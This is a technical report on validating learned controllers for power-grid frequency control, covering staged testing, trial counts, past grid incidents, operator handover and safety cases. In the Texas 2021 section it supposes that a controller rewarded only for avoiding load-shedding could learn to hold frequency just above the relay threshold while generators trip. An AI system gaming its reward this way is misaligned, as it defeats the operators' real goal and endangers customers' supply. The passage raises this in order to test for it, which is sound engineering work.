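
A test plan should give the controller more control over the grid only as the evidence improves. The pass criteria below are suggestions for the 100 GW·s worked example, not an industry standard.

| Stage | Purpose | Pass criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Find failures cheaply across the full range of inertia, load and faults | No load shedding that ordinary droop would have avoided, in at least 3,000 random disturbances |
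| Hardware-in-the-loop | Measure the real device's delays and its response to false readings | Power starts to change within 0.5 s in every run; recorded phase steps cause no large swing; the fallback takes over when a tester unplugs a cable |
| Running alongside the live grid without authority | Compare the controller's commands with what the grid needed, using real measurements | A year without an unexplained command, including several large disturbances |
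| Limited authority | Check that commands have the expected effect on real equipment | With a cap of 0.1 GW, delivered power matches the commands, and safeguards act rarely and correctly |
| Full authority | Get the full benefit while watching for rare failures | A separate review for each increase in the cap; return to the previous stage after any unexplained action |

The first criterion compares the controller with ordinary droop control because some losses are too large for any controller to handle. The test disturbances should include sudden losses of demand, such as data centres disconnecting.

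*OptiQU* (2026) describes a similar progression for voltage control on local networks. In a laboratory, a power amplifier connects real solar inverters, charging points and batteries to a real-time simulation of the rest of the network. The set-up also imitates the communication links. Engineers check that the laboratory matches field conditions, and they deploy an algorithm only after it has worked in the laboratory.

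Running the controller without authority exposes it to real sensors and noise, but can't show whether it is stable. Its commands aren't carried out, so the grid doesn't respond to them, and a controller that would overcorrect causes no oscillation. Hardware-in-the-loop tests include the grid's response, but only a simulated one. The limited-authority stage is therefore the first test of stability on the real grid, which is why it keeps the 0.1 GW cap suggested earlier.

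### What to measure

Six measures cover most of what an approver needs to know:

- Nadir: reported with the inertia and starting frequency.
- RoCoF: the highest value in the run, over a stated measurement window.
- Settling time: how long frequency takes to enter a chosen band and stay there.
- Time to first correct action: the time from when the disturbance reaches the controller's own sensor until delivered power has moved the right way by a set amount, such as 10% of what the grid needs.
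- Rate of limit violations: the share of runs in which frequency or another quantity crosses its limit.
- Rate of needless intervention: how often the controller or a safeguard acts when no action was necessary.

Each result should include the worst run as well as the average, since one bad run in a thousand hardly changes an average. Engineers also need to score the learned controller and its safeguards separately, because a good fallback can make a useless controller look safe.

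Shared test cases would make results easier to compare. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) worked with grid operators to build RL2Grid, a benchmark that standardises the tasks, inputs and actions for reinforcement learning (RL), but it doesn't cover frequency control. They write that existing RL methods don't handle the hard physical limits and long-term goals of real grids well.

### Changing the inertia

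*Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (Shamseldein, 2026) tested a learned secondary controller on a simulated 140-bus model of the grid in north-eastern North America. The controller is a Decision Transformer, a neural network that is similar to a language model but predicts the next control action instead of the next word. It was trained on 12 hours of simulated operation under a conventional controller.

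Each command must pass two safety checks. One estimates the flow on every line, and the other uses the swing equation to predict frequency over the next second. If the command fails either check, a conventional AGC program supplies one instead. The table shows how often this happened at different levels of inertia, expressed as stored energy divided by the generators' rated capacity.

| Inertia | Share of commands overridden |
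|---|---|
| 5.2 s (original grid) | 99.9% |
| 4.1 s | 99.9% |
| 3.1 s (the main test case) | 1.6% |
| 2.1 s | 11.5% |

The learned controller was almost never in charge at the two higher inertia levels, although higher inertia makes frequency easier to control. A tester who treated low inertia as the worst case would have missed this. Shamseldein attributes the result to the network having been trained on the 3.1-second grid, but also reports that the training data varied inertia between 3 and 8 seconds, a range that includes both higher levels. Either that description of the training data is wrong or something else about those grids caused the poor performance. Engineers should test throughout the training range as well as outside it.

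Shamseldein reports that the fallback kept frequency safe at every level, but the simulator made that result almost inevitable. As the paper acknowledges, the simulator balances generation and demand at each step, which holds frequency near 60 Hz under every controller. The reported figures are also inconsistent. The paper gives a nadir of 59.41 Hz and a RoCoF below 0.01 Hz per second, but at that rate frequency could fall by no more than 0.4 Hz in a 40-second run. The tests therefore show how often the checks reject a command, but not how well the system controls frequency.

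Different training runs also produced very different controllers. In the standard tests, the safety checks overrode the main version on 0.78% of steps. They overrode a version retrained on all the data on 14% of steps, and a third version, trained with different settings, on 95 to 100%. Test results therefore apply only to the weights that were tested, and a retrained network should go back to the first stage.

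Slow swings between regions are another concern. Conventional AGC more than doubled the damping of the main swing, at about 1.9 Hz, while the learned controller left it unchanged. Shamseldein argues that the linear analysis behind these results can't capture the learned controller's strategy, but a separate measure from the simulations also showed less damping with that controller. The swing-equation check can't detect such swings because it treats the whole grid as one machine, so testers should record frequency in each region, not only the average.

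### New faults, lost lines and delayed signals

Shamseldein also simulated the loss of each of the 20 most heavily loaded lines. The power-flow program found a solution for only one. Shamseldein attributes this to the grid model, which may be right, but the other 19 cases have no results and can't be counted as passes. They could include the most dangerous line losses.

Two other simulation studies tested controllers on short circuits that were not in their training data. *Inertia-Informed Federated Learning Control Framework for Distributed Smart Grid Resilience* (2026) trained neural networks separately at different generators, then combined their weights, taking account of each machine's inertia. The networks were trained on one short circuit and controlled nine of the ten generators during four new short circuits. The grid stabilised in three of the four. Even if those four were a random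 sample, the result would be consistent with a true failure rate as high as 75%, at 95% confidence.

In simulation, adding RoCoF to the inputs improved damping the most. On a real grid, a short circuit causes a phase step, which can make RoCoF readings badly wrong for a fraction of a second. RoCoF could therefore be the least reliable input there, so engineers should repeat the test with realistic sensor readings.

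*Federated Physics-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Stability Control in Smart Grids* (2026) reports that the grid took 7 to 12 seconds to settle after three faults that were not in the training data. The slowest recovery, almost 31 seconds, followed a training fault that disconnected a line and so changed the grid's resting point. A new fault can be easier to recover from than a familiar one, so good results on new faults mean little unless those faults are at least as severe as the training faults.

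Longer communication delays need a separate test. *Communication-aware Wide-Area Damping Control using Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares a learned controller with a conventional one that estimates the delay and compensates for it. When the estimate was less accurate, the conventional controller allowed a larger frequency deviation and took longer to settle. The learned controller doesn't need an estimate and had the smallest deviations. The paper plots the worst scenario for each delay, which is good practice. One set of tests used delays of up to 0.1 seconds. For a safety case, testers should keep increasing the delay until control fails, to find the delay margin.

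There is less evidence on noisy or missing data. Shamseldein leaves delayed, corrupted and missing measurements to future work. Justin and Paternain did remove some measurements in their load-shedding study, and one of their classifiers then became much too confident that the grid was safe.

An attacker could also falsify the controller's inputs. On the steep part of the learned battery curve, a false frequency change of 0.05 Hz moves the output by about 24 MW, compared with 10 MW on the ordinary droop line. Damare and colleagues showed in solar-inverter simulations that switching to a fallback is one defence. An independent sensor and a cap on the learned correction would also limit the harm.

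Grid operators face a similar problem without AI. Verzi, Guttromson and Sorensen (2022) point out in *Machine Learning Solutions for a Stable Grid Recovery* that operators study a range of conditions in advance, and that safety margins are largely unknown if the grid goes far outside that range. They trained RL agents to guide a small simulated grid back to a secure state, and compared one of them with two baselines: an agent that acted at random and an agent that always took the best immediate step. Frequency tests should include simple baselines like these, because a complicated controller that barely beats a simple rule isn't worth the difficulty of approving.

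### Reinforcement learning against a Lyapunov-based design

A wide-area controller uses measurements from across the grid to send extra commands to many power plants. In *Wide-Area Feedback Control for Renewables-Heavy Power Systems*, Nadeem, Bahavarnia and Taha (2025) designed one such controller with RL and another with a Lyapunov function, then compared them in simulation. Wind and solar supplied about two-thirds of the power on each test grid. The frequency deviations below are the paper's figures, converted to hertz for a 60 Hz grid.

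| Disturbance | Primary control only | With Lyapunov-based controller | With RL controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9-bus grid, load up 70% | 0.90 Hz | 0.24 Hz | 0.22 Hz |
| 9-bus grid, load down 50% | 0.78 Hz | 0.22 Hz | 0.23 Hz |
| 9-bus grid, load up 60% and less sunlight | 1.14 Hz | 0.16 Hz | 0.17 Hz |
| 39-bus grid, load up 0.3% | 0.16 Hz | 0.0008 Hz | 0.0011 Hz |
| 39-bus grid, load up 4% and less sunlight | 0.47 Hz | 0.011 Hz | 0.013 Hz |

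The two designs performed almost equally well, and both did much better than primary control alone. Both damped oscillations after a short circuit on the 9-bus grid. The Lyapunov-based design took 2.2 seconds to compute for the 9-bus grid and 53 seconds for the 39-bus grid, while RL took 6.3 and 8.3 hours.

The similar results are unsurprising because both controllers have the same form. Nadeem and colleagues extract the RL controller's weights from the trained network and apply them as a linear rule, so each command is a weighted sum of the measured deviations. The experiment therefore compares two ways of choosing the weights. It doesn't show whether a more flexible neural network would do better.

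The tests on the larger grid were also very mild. The load increase, which Nadeem and colleagues liken to the loss of a generator, was 0.3% of the 39-bus grid's load, or only about 6 MW. With ordinary 5% droop, frequency would settle only about 0.01 Hz lower after such an increase, so the 0.16 Hz deviation under primary control looks suspiciously large. The tests show little about how either controller would handle a serious loss on that grid.

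Nadeem and colleagues consider RL's main advantage to be that it doesn't need an accurate grid model, whereas the Lyapunov-based design must be recalculated when the grid changes substantially. But their RL agent trained on a simulated grid, so errors in the simulator would affect it too. Training on the real grid would avoid this, but trial and error there would be dangerous. The RL controller also has no stability guarantee, and neither design accounts for communication delays. Nadeem and colleagues don't recommend one over the other. For a grid with a usable model, however, the Lyapunov-based design looks like the better choice because it performed as well, has a stability proof for an approximate model, and can be updated within a minute.

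### Hardware tests in 2025 and 2026

*Frequency Control in Microgrids* (Breesam, Alamian and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest hardware test to the frequency task. Its inverter imitates a rotating generator, and a small neural network adjusts the imitated inertia, damping and droop as conditions change. In a hardware-in-the-loop test of a microgrid, the controller ran on an inexpensive embedded processor. The controller kept frequency deviations below 0.03 Hz and recovered faster than the two methods it was compared with.

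This network keeps training while it runs, so the controller may behave differently a month after it passes the test. Engineers should freeze the weights before testing a controller for a public grid.

Computing power is unlikely to be an obstacle. *Grid-Connected, Data-Driven Inverter Control, Theory to Hardware* (2025) describes a controller that uses recorded data to predict how an inverter will respond. The controller ran 100 times a second on a microcontroller costing about $10. The test used two 3-kilovolt-ampere converters, one of which imitated a grid at exactly 50 Hz while the other followed a power set-point. Because the frequency never changed, the test doesn't show how the controller would respond to a disturbance.

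Liu and colleagues tested their projection layer on a real converter but ran the frequency controller itself only in simulation. There, the controller's inputs included the exact size of the power imbalance, which no sensor on a real grid measures directly. A complete hardware-in-the-loop test would have to supply an estimate instead, with realistic errors and delay.

A 100 MW plant is too large for most laboratories, but engineers could test one of its inverters and simulate the others. *Experimental Multi-site Testbed for Advanced Control and Optimization of Hybrid Energy Systems* (2025) used a similar method to smooth solar output. It combined a real 1.2-kilowatt battery with a simulated 7.2-kilowatt one and divided the required power between them according to their ratings. Engineers who tested a plant this way would be assuming that every inverter behaves like the model.

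### Many controllers acting at once

A controller can pass every test alone and still destabilize the grid when many batteries use it. In the earlier calculation for the 100 GW·s grid, thirty batteries on the steep part of the learned curve made the frequency oscillate. With ten batteries, the delay margin is about 1.3 seconds, well above the half-second delay, so the grid is stable. Engineers would therefore not see the oscillation in a trial with ten batteries.

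*AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025) describes RAND's simulations of a different kind of interaction, on a grid with more and more AI users. Power producers try to minimize their costs, while companies that manage customers' demand try to maximize the benefit from consumption. All of them lose points if generation and demand don't match. In each round, one operator can change its decision, unless a communication fault has cut it off. Performance is the total benefit minus the costs and the penalty for any mismatch.

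Tapia and colleagues gave some operators different AI capabilities, such as faster or more reliable decisions. Only the ability to consider more options than other operators caused harm. If too many operators had it, they could push the grid into a worse outcome from which it did not recover. Operators without AI slowed the effects of other operators' poor decisions.

The model doesn't include inertia or frequency and measures time in rounds instead of seconds, so it can't predict how many learned controllers a real grid could tolerate. It also uses only one algorithm, and the working paper had not been through formal peer review. Still, the results are a good reason for engineers to test mixtures of controllers, for example by simulating a grid in which learned controllers from several manufacturers provide 10%, 50% and then all of the fast response.

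Tapia and colleagues suggest limiting the actions AI can take or keeping it away from critical parts of the grid. RAND also wants companies to report any use of AI in the electricity system and to test it first in a restricted "sandbox". Reporting would be especially useful for frequency control, since engineers can't simulate a realistic mix of controllers if they don't know which ones are already running.

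Customers' equipment adds further uncertainty, because people may ignore a request or do the opposite. *Collaborative Load Management with Safety Assurance in Smart Grids*, by Tan, Nguyen and Yau, presents a scheme for managing an overloaded grid without depending on every customer to cooperate. The scheme uses time-to-being-unsafe, the shortest time before rising demand could leave the grid unable to withstand a fault. A small neural network estimates this time from power-flow sensors in the operator's own part of the grid.

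When the time drops below a warning threshold, the scheme sends customers a request to reduce their demand according to a schedule. If it drops below a lower, emergency threshold, the scheme disconnects some load immediately. In simulations of a 37-bus grid with real demand records, customers could resolve an overload without load shedding if enough of them kept to the schedule.

The scheme acts before a fault, so it doesn't replace fast frequency control. But the same principle would work for a large group of home batteries. The operator could rely on them only while there was still time to switch to something more dependable, such as load shedding. Tests should vary how many batteries respond and include some that charge when they should discharge. The neural network that estimates the remaining time also needs testing, because an overestimate would delay load shedding.

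### How many trials are enough

Suppose a controller has a probability p of failing in each disturbance, and the disturbances are independent. The chance of getting through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

To show with 95% confidence that a controller fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 disturbances, engineers therefore need about 3,000 trials without a failure. At ten large disturbances a year, field experience would take 300 years. Any failures increase the number of trials:

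| Failures observed | Upper bound on the failure rate | Trials needed for 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 ÷ n | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 ÷ n | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3 ÷ n | 6,300 |

A rule that allows no failures will sometimes reject a good controller. A controller that fails in 1 in 10,000 disturbances has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials. Engineers can decide in advance to allow one failure in a longer test, but they should still investigate its cause. If they retrain the network after a failure, they restart the count at zero with new random disturbances, because the network may simply have learned the old ones.

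Installing more copies of the controller does little to speed up field experience. A hundred identical batteries on one grid all experience the same disturbance, and a flaw in their shared neural network would probably make them fail together, so each disturbance counts as one trial. Ten separate grids would provide more independent disturbances, but their inertia and typical losses differ.

Simulation makes it practical to run thousands of trials. At the 40 seconds per run that Yuan and colleagues reported for their small grid, 3,000 trials would take about 33 hours on one computer. Hardware-in-the-loop tests run in real time, so 3,000 two-minute trials would take 100 hours plus the time to recharge the battery. Simulation also lets engineers focus on rare conditions. If large losses at low inertia make up 2% of disturbances, a random set of 3,000 contains only about 60 of them, enough to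 show a failure rate below 5% in those conditions. A separate set of 3,000 such losses would lower that bound to 0.1%.

The 3 ÷ n rule holds for simulated trials only if engineers draw the disturbances at random, in realistic proportions. A computer search for the worst cases is an excellent way to find faults, but its results don't belong in the formula. The simulator also has to reproduce everything that could make the controller fail. If a share q of real disturbances contains something that the simulator leaves out,

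real failure rate = (1 − q) × failure rate in simulation + q × failure rate in the missing cases

Suppose 2% of real disturbances include an effect that is missing from the simulator, such as repeated voltage dips, and the controller fails in half of them. Its real failure rate is then at least 1%, ten times the target of 0.1%, however many simulated trials it passes. Replaying recorded disturbances through the simulator helps to reveal missing effects. But if engineers replay 20 recordings and find nothing missing, as many as 14% of real disturbances could still include an effect the simulator lacks. Engineers should add each new recording to the tests, and if it reveals a missing effect, correct the simulator and repeat the trials.

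## Handing decisions to human operators

In the 100 GW·s worked example, frequency reaches its nadir 4.67 seconds after the loss, when an operator would probably still be reading the first alarm, so automatic control and its automatic fallback have to handle that first fall alone. Operators can then call up reserves, change imports and exports and, as a last resort, order local networks to disconnect customers, all of which takes minutes. The evidence on operators comes from grids with conventional automation, and the main experiment on automated advice used a simulated flight task.

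Fast response dealt with one British disturbance, but operators had to find more power during another. In the first, a link importing 1 GW from Belgium tripped, and frequency fell to 49.594 Hz but returned to normal within a minute, according to Current±'s *Frequency response providers called into action following Belgian interconnector trip*. In the second, on the evening of 23 June 2026, frequency never went that low, but it kept dropping out of its normal range for about two hours.

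### Ohio, August 2003: alarms that stopped

Shortly after 14:14 on 14 August 2003, the alarm software failed in the control room of FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio. The screens didn't show the fault, so a failing grid looked the same as a healthy one. The US–Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004) found in its *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* that the operators took more than an hour to realise that their computers weren't working properly.

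In that time, high-voltage lines began to sag into trees and trip. A neighbouring utility had already phoned about a line that had briefly disconnected, but the operators saw no alarm for it and trusted their screens. Computer staff restarted a failed server without checking with the operators that the alarms had come back. The third major line tripped at about 15:42 and another at 16:06, after which the failure spread until about 50 million people had no power.

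The task force thought that disconnecting about 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 16:06 could have prevented the August 2003 blackout. The operators had 24 minutes to do this after the third line tripped, but they didn't know they needed to.

The original problem was overloaded lines and low voltage, not low frequency, and no learned software was involved. But the same lack of alarms could hide a fault in a learned controller. One remedy is to have the alarm system send a test alarm every minute and the display show how long ago the last one arrived.

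A second lapse that day involved a program that estimates the state of the grid and only gives information. An analyst at the regional coordinator turned off the program's automatic trigger to fix an error, then forgot to turn it back on.

### Texas, February 2021: under five minutes to spare

In the early hours of 15 February 2021, cold weather was shutting down Texas power stations faster than operators could reduce demand. Operators ordered the first disconnections about half an hour before frequency fell below 59.4 Hz. Texas rules allowed generators to trip after nine minutes below that level, and frequency stayed there for 4 minutes and 23 seconds, which left a margin of 4 minutes and 37 seconds. In less than an hour, operators ordered local utilities to disconnect about 10,500 MW of demand. Staff of NERC and FERC, the federal energy regulator, published their investigation as *The February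 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas and the South Central United States* (2021).

The lowest frequency was 59.302 Hz. Relays in Texas start shedding load at 59.3 Hz, so this last automatic safeguard did not act while the generators' timers ran, and operators had to correct the frequency.

A learned controller could make this problem worse. If its reward penalised only frequencies that trigger load shedding, it might learn to hold frequency at 59.35 Hz. The relays would never operate, and after nine minutes the generators would start to trip. This is an inference, but engineers can test for it in a simulation that runs for at least ten minutes and includes the generators' timers.

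### Britain, June 2026: two hours of low frequency

*Management of frequency during extreme weather (week commencing 22 June)*, by Dyke, the system operator's director of system operations, gives the lowest frequency on 23 June as 49.66 Hz, within the statutory limit of 49.5 Hz. Extreme heat had kept demand high, wind was low, and less gas generation than usual was available. Hackaday, a technology site, reports 49.657 Hz but implies that disconnections could start at about 49.5 Hz, although the automatic relays start at 48.8 Hz.

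The most detailed public timeline is Watt-Logic's *NESO cutting exports during a low frequency event* (2026), by an energy consultant who is often critical of NESO. It reports that frequency fell below 49.8 Hz several times between 18:30 and 20:30. NESO had already traded with neighbouring countries up to its limit of 1,500 MW per half-hour. It then cut exports, first to the Netherlands and then to France. Ofgem's *Post-event regulatory review of the operation and management of the electricity system* (2026) confirms that NESO issued an Emergency Instruction on the Dutch link and requested Emergency Assistance on the French one.

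Hackaday also credits French imports with the recovery, whereas Watt-Logic attributes it to the cut in exports. Both have the same effect on frequency, because each megawatt that Britain stops exporting is available at home. But the neighbouring grid has to replace that power, so this remedy depends on other countries having some to spare. NESO used the remedy again in October 2026, according to the full title of its *Emergency Assistance* (2026).

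The indicators gave little warning of the trouble on 23 June. NESO's *National Electricity Transmission System Status Report* (2026) listed a minimum margin of 8,617 MW for that day, after allowing for likely breakdowns, and placed it in the last half-hour before midnight, hours after the trouble came. Watt-Logic's figures put late-afternoon demand over 1,500 MW above the day-ahead forecast, an error as large as the biggest generation loss in the status report. NESO updates its forecasts during the day without publishing them, so the control room may have had better numbers. Hackaday adds that staff couldn't see how much rooftop solar was producing.

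Whether the grid was secure that evening is still in dispute. Dyke writes that no lines or cables were overloaded. But Watt-Logic's *Is Ofgem failing in its statutory duties* (2026) cites a report in *The Times* that, according to internal NESO documents, operators exceeded five transmission constraints, one by 700 MW, and "system security was compromised". NESO confirmed that the documents were genuine but called them preliminary. Both accounts could be true, because operators often limit the flow on a line so that the others could cope if it failed. Exceeding such a limit does not overload any line until a fault occurs. As of 19 October 2026, Ofgem had not decided the question, and it aims to publish its conclusions by 31 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Britain’s Grid Inquiry Finds No Evidence Staff Were Told to Hide Records* (2026).

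During a long spell of low frequency, automatic control also has less time to respond to a sudden loss. On the worked example's grid, starting at 49.66 Hz instead of 50 Hz reduces the time budget from 2.2 seconds to about 0.9 and lowers the nadir to about 49.0 Hz. The actual outcome would be worse, because devices on droop would already be using part of their response.

Ofgem has asked NESO to judge whether its control room staff could realistically have taken the actions that would have been needed after a fault, given the pressure on them, the time they had and the information in front of them. Anyone who approves a learned controller because "an operator can intervene" should have to answer the same question about that intervention, using measured times.

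### How a learned controller changes the job

An operator can check a battery on ordinary droop control against a straight line relating power output to frequency, but has no such simple rule for a learned controller with several inputs. An unusually low output might be a fault or the correct response.

The learned controller can also make the grid look healthier than it is. Suppose frequency stays 0.25 Hz low for two hours, roughly as it did on the June evening. With ordinary droop, the 100 MW battery from earlier examples supplies 50 MW throughout and uses 100 MWh. With the learned curve it supplies about 76 MW, which holds frequency up better but empties a 100 MWh battery in 79 minutes. Frequency would then drop while the operators thought the problem was under control. Operators couldn't see this coming from frequency alone, so their display should also show how many minutes the batteries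 can sustain their present output.

Alarms are likely to arrive together, because many plants may run the same software and detect the same disturbance. If one phase step made 200 battery plants raise three alarms each, an operator who spent five seconds on each would need 50 minutes to read them. The control room needs a single message that gives the number of plants affected and the total change in power, and lets the operator open the details with one click.

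Operators also get less practice. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that automation leaves people with the hardest cases while taking away the routine work that kept them skilled. A secondary controller that handles all routine operation would have this effect on grid operators, who would take over only after the software had failed to handle something unusual.

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated aid over other evidence. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flight task. Some students had a computer aid that was usually right, and the others had only the instruments. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to point out, while students without it noticed 97% of those events. When the aid recommended a wrong action, about 65% of responses followed it, even though the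 instruments contradicted it.

A reliable aid can still help. If people respond to everything it flags, a person using an aid that misses 1% of events would miss only about 0.4%, compared with 3% for a person alone. On the same assumption, the aid does harm once it misses more than about 7% of events. A learned aid could miss far fewer than that on an ordinary day but far more in a disturbance unlike its training data, which is when operators need it most. These estimates are based on students in a flight simulator, so the break-even point for trained grid operators could be quite different. A utility could measure it by inserting wrong advice into its own simulator sessions.

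### What advisory tools may and may not do

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) and Amazon Web Services (AWS) are developing AI tools to advise grid operators. The tools use neuro-symbolic AI, which combines pattern recognition with explicit knowledge, here of grid physics, because large language models, which predict likely words, can give confident wrong answers. According to AZoM, the tools could advise on where to cut power during a wildfire, how to maintain supply in a hurricane, or how to respond to an attack. The announcement contains no results, so it isn't evidence that operators make better decisions with the tools.

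Todd Hay, a researcher at PNNL, rightly notes that data centres' demand can change within tens of milliseconds, too fast for people to keep up, and argues that operators need automated tools and decision support. A tool that leaves the decision to a person can't correct a change that fast, but it can help the operator decide what to do over the following ten minutes, for instance by narrowing large amounts of data down to a few likely causes.

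*Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition in which software agents had to warn a human operator before losing control of a simulated grid. Each agent had a limited budget for the operator's attention, so it couldn't succeed by raising alarms constantly. The agents managed overloaded lines, but the same scoring would suit a frequency controller.

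An advisory tool can safely rank alarms, forecast the margin and propose which areas to disconnect. It should have no connection that lets it open a breaker or change a set-point, and it shouldn't be able to silence an alarm or replace the raw measurements on the screen. A conventional simulation should check the effect of any action the tool proposes before the operator sees the proposal. The proposal should show how old its data is, since advice based on the day-ahead forecast for 23 June would have relied on a late-afternoon demand figure that was over 1,500 MW too low.

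### A workable handover

The arrangement below is a suggestion for a learned controller in the worked example, not an industry standard.

| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| What does the operator see? | Frequency from an independent sensor; which controller is in charge; its present output beside what the conventional controller would do; minutes of battery energy left; age of the data |
| Who may switch it off? | Any operator on shift, at once and without permission |
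| Who may switch it on again? | Two people, one of them an engineer who has established why it was off |
| What state does it leave behind? | Droop active everywhere; each plant starts from its present output; load-shedding relays unchanged |
| How often do people rehearse? | Each operator twice a year in a simulator; one live switch-off every three months, at a quiet time |

Switching the machine-learning controller off has to be easier than switching it on, because a needless return to conventional control slightly reduces performance, while hesitation could leave customers without power. Managers also need to say in advance that they won't blame anyone for a cautious decision. After the June event, the law firm Eversheds Sutherland interviewed 36 witnesses at NESO. It found no evidence for claims that staff had been told to conceal or alter records, but it found "high levels of stress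 and concern" in the control room, according to LBC's *Staff at Britain’s grid operator did not cover up blackout risks*. Several witnesses thought senior managers didn't understand the pressures there. Operators should therefore help to write the handover procedure, regardless of what the legal duty of human oversight requires.

Switching off a learned controller can cause a disturbance. If operators removed 900 MW of learned response in one step while it was helping, the grid would lose nearly as much power as in the worked example. Fading it out over a minute would remove only 15 MW per second, and droop and reserves could take over. If the learned response is pushing frequency the wrong way, the plant should stop it immediately. The operator therefore needs two clearly labelled commands, one to fade the response out and one to stop it at once.

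In secondary control, if the conventional AGC program keeps adding up past errors while the learned controller is running, it may have stored a large correction by the time an operator switches back. The power stations' set-points would then jump suddenly. Engineers can prevent this by continually resetting the stored sum to match the plants' actual output.

Rehearsals show how long operators take to respond, which engineers need to know to set the controller's limits. Suppose the slowest operator takes five minutes to notice that a secondary controller is drifting the wrong way and switch it off, and the grid has 300 MW of reserve available to cover the error. The controller may then drift from the conventional program's output by at most 60 MW per minute, or 4 MW in each four-second cycle, which is a fifth of the speed at which the faulty agent moved in the earlier example.

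Handover plans should assume the slowest operator response time, measured in drills where the operator had other work to do and didn't know a fault was coming. Some drills should reproduce the 2003 Ohio control-room failure, in which alarms silently stopped working. In others, the controller should do something strange but correct, because operators who learn that every drill ends with switching it off will do so without checking whether it has failed.

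## Assembling the safety case and meeting the law

A safety case gathers calculations, proofs and test results into one argument that someone other than the designer can check. Engineers usually build it as a tree, with one claim at the top, narrower claims beneath it and evidence under each of those. The illustration below covers three identical 100 MW battery plants that together provide 0.3 GW of the 100 GW·s grid's 1.2 GW response. Ordinary droop can use two-thirds of each plant's power, and a learned correction can add or subtract up to a third. The total correction from the three plants therefore can't exceed 0.1 GW, the limit suggested earlier.

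### A safety case for three battery plants

The top claim is that after a sudden loss of generation, frequency stays above 49.0 Hz whatever the neural network commands. It holds only within these operating limits:

- The loss is at most 1 GW.
- The grid still stores at least 95 GW·s afterwards.
- Frequency was at least 49.85 Hz beforehand.
- Other providers deliver 0.9 GW, starting within half a second and finishing 5 seconds later.
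- Voltage is normal, and each battery has enough charge for the whole service.

Conventional code also holds the correction at zero until frequency is 0.15 Hz from nominal, caps it at 33 MW per plant, and makes it take 5 seconds to reach that cap. If the grid leaves the operating limits, or the operator's latest inertia figure is too old, the plants gradually reduce the correction to zero and droop control continues.

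Suppose the neural network pushes the wrong way throughout the disturbance. Droop supplies 0.2 GW, the correction takes away 0.1 GW, and the other providers add 0.9 GW, so the total response is 1.0 GW instead of the 1.2 GW it would be if the correction pushed the right way. The response takes 5 seconds to match the loss, and by then the rotors have lost 0.5 + 2.5 = 3.0 GW·s of energy. With 95 GW·s stored, frequency falls by 0.79 Hz, from 49.85 to 49.06 Hz. If the correction starts at the instant of the loss, half a second before droop, frequency falls by another 0.01 Hz. The claim still holds, and the calculation makes no assumption about how well the network has learned.

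The argument depends on limiting the correction's speed as well as its size. Without the speed limit, the correction could jump to 0.1 GW in the wrong direction, and frequency would reach about 48.98 Hz. Doubling the size limit to 0.2 GW would invalidate the argument, because a reversed correction would leave a total response of only 0.8 GW. The safety case would then depend on how often the network makes mistakes, which takes thousands of trials to establish.

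| Sub-claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Limits: conventional code always enforces the cap, the speed limit and the operating limits | Code review and tests of every boundary | The operator's inertia figure may be too high |
| Timing: droop starts within 0.5 s | Slowest result from hardware-in-the-loop tests | New firmware could add delay |
| Stability: the three plants together respond at no more than 1.4 GW per hertz | Stability proof, a check of the final weights, and the measured delay | The proof assumes steady voltage, and the speed limit adds lag |
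| Fallback: droop continues if the learned part stops or freezes | Tests with unplugged cables, frozen sensors and old messages | A phase step can mislead two sensors at once |
| Testing: the correction rarely makes a disturbance worse | 3,000 random simulated disturbances without a failure, then a year alongside the live grid | The simulator may leave something out |
| Change control: the plants run only the approved version | A digital fingerprint of the weights, settings and firmware, checked at every start | The grid can change while the software stays the same |

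The stability limit leaves a wide margin. With 95 GW·s of stored energy and a half-second delay, oscillations would start to grow when the response reached about 12 GW per hertz. But governors elsewhere on the grid take up part of that margin, so the operator has to supply a figure for them.

The most serious doubt is whether the other providers would deliver in full. If they fell 17% short, as Britain's primary response did in August 2019, they would supply about 0.75 GW instead of 0.9. With a reversed correction, the total would be 0.85 GW, too little to match the loss. Damping would probably stop the fall in frequency, but the safety case shouldn't rely on that without records to support it. The operator could restore the claim by contracting 1.1 GW from the other providers instead of 0.9.

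Some of the evidence in the table is also less independent than it appears. If the simulated trials and the hardware tests use the same grid model, an error in that model weakens both. An assessor should ask which single mistake would undermine the most rows, and should see the failed tests as well as the successful ones. A full case would also need a matching claim for a sudden loss of demand, with an upper limit on frequency.

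### Where functional-safety standards fit badly

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions. Engineers start with a hazard analysis, then give each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. Higher levels require stricter methods. For a function that must act more than once a year, each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour.

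A controller that faces ten large disturbances a year and fails in 1 of every 1,000 would fail about once a century, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ times an hour. That rate is just inside the range for SIL 1, the lowest level. The safety case's 3,000 trials without a failure therefore support only a SIL 1 failure rate. By the same calculation, SIL 3 would require more than 34,000 trials without a failure.

Even that comparison is too favorable, because the failure rates in IEC 61508 are for random hardware failures. A software fault is present from the start, so for software the standard relies on how engineers specify, write and check the program. They trace each requirement to the lines of code that meet it, which they can't do with a neural network's weights.

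Test coverage, the share of a program's branches that tests have exercised, is also of little use for a neural network. The learned battery curve has three units, each either on or off. A test at slightly below nominal frequency switches all three off, and another at 0.4 Hz above nominal switches all three on. Those two tests exercise every branch but miss the steep section between 0.1 and 0.3 Hz, where the oscillations would start. The 2010 edition also lists artificial intelligence as a technique for correcting faults, and advises against it at SIL 2 and above.

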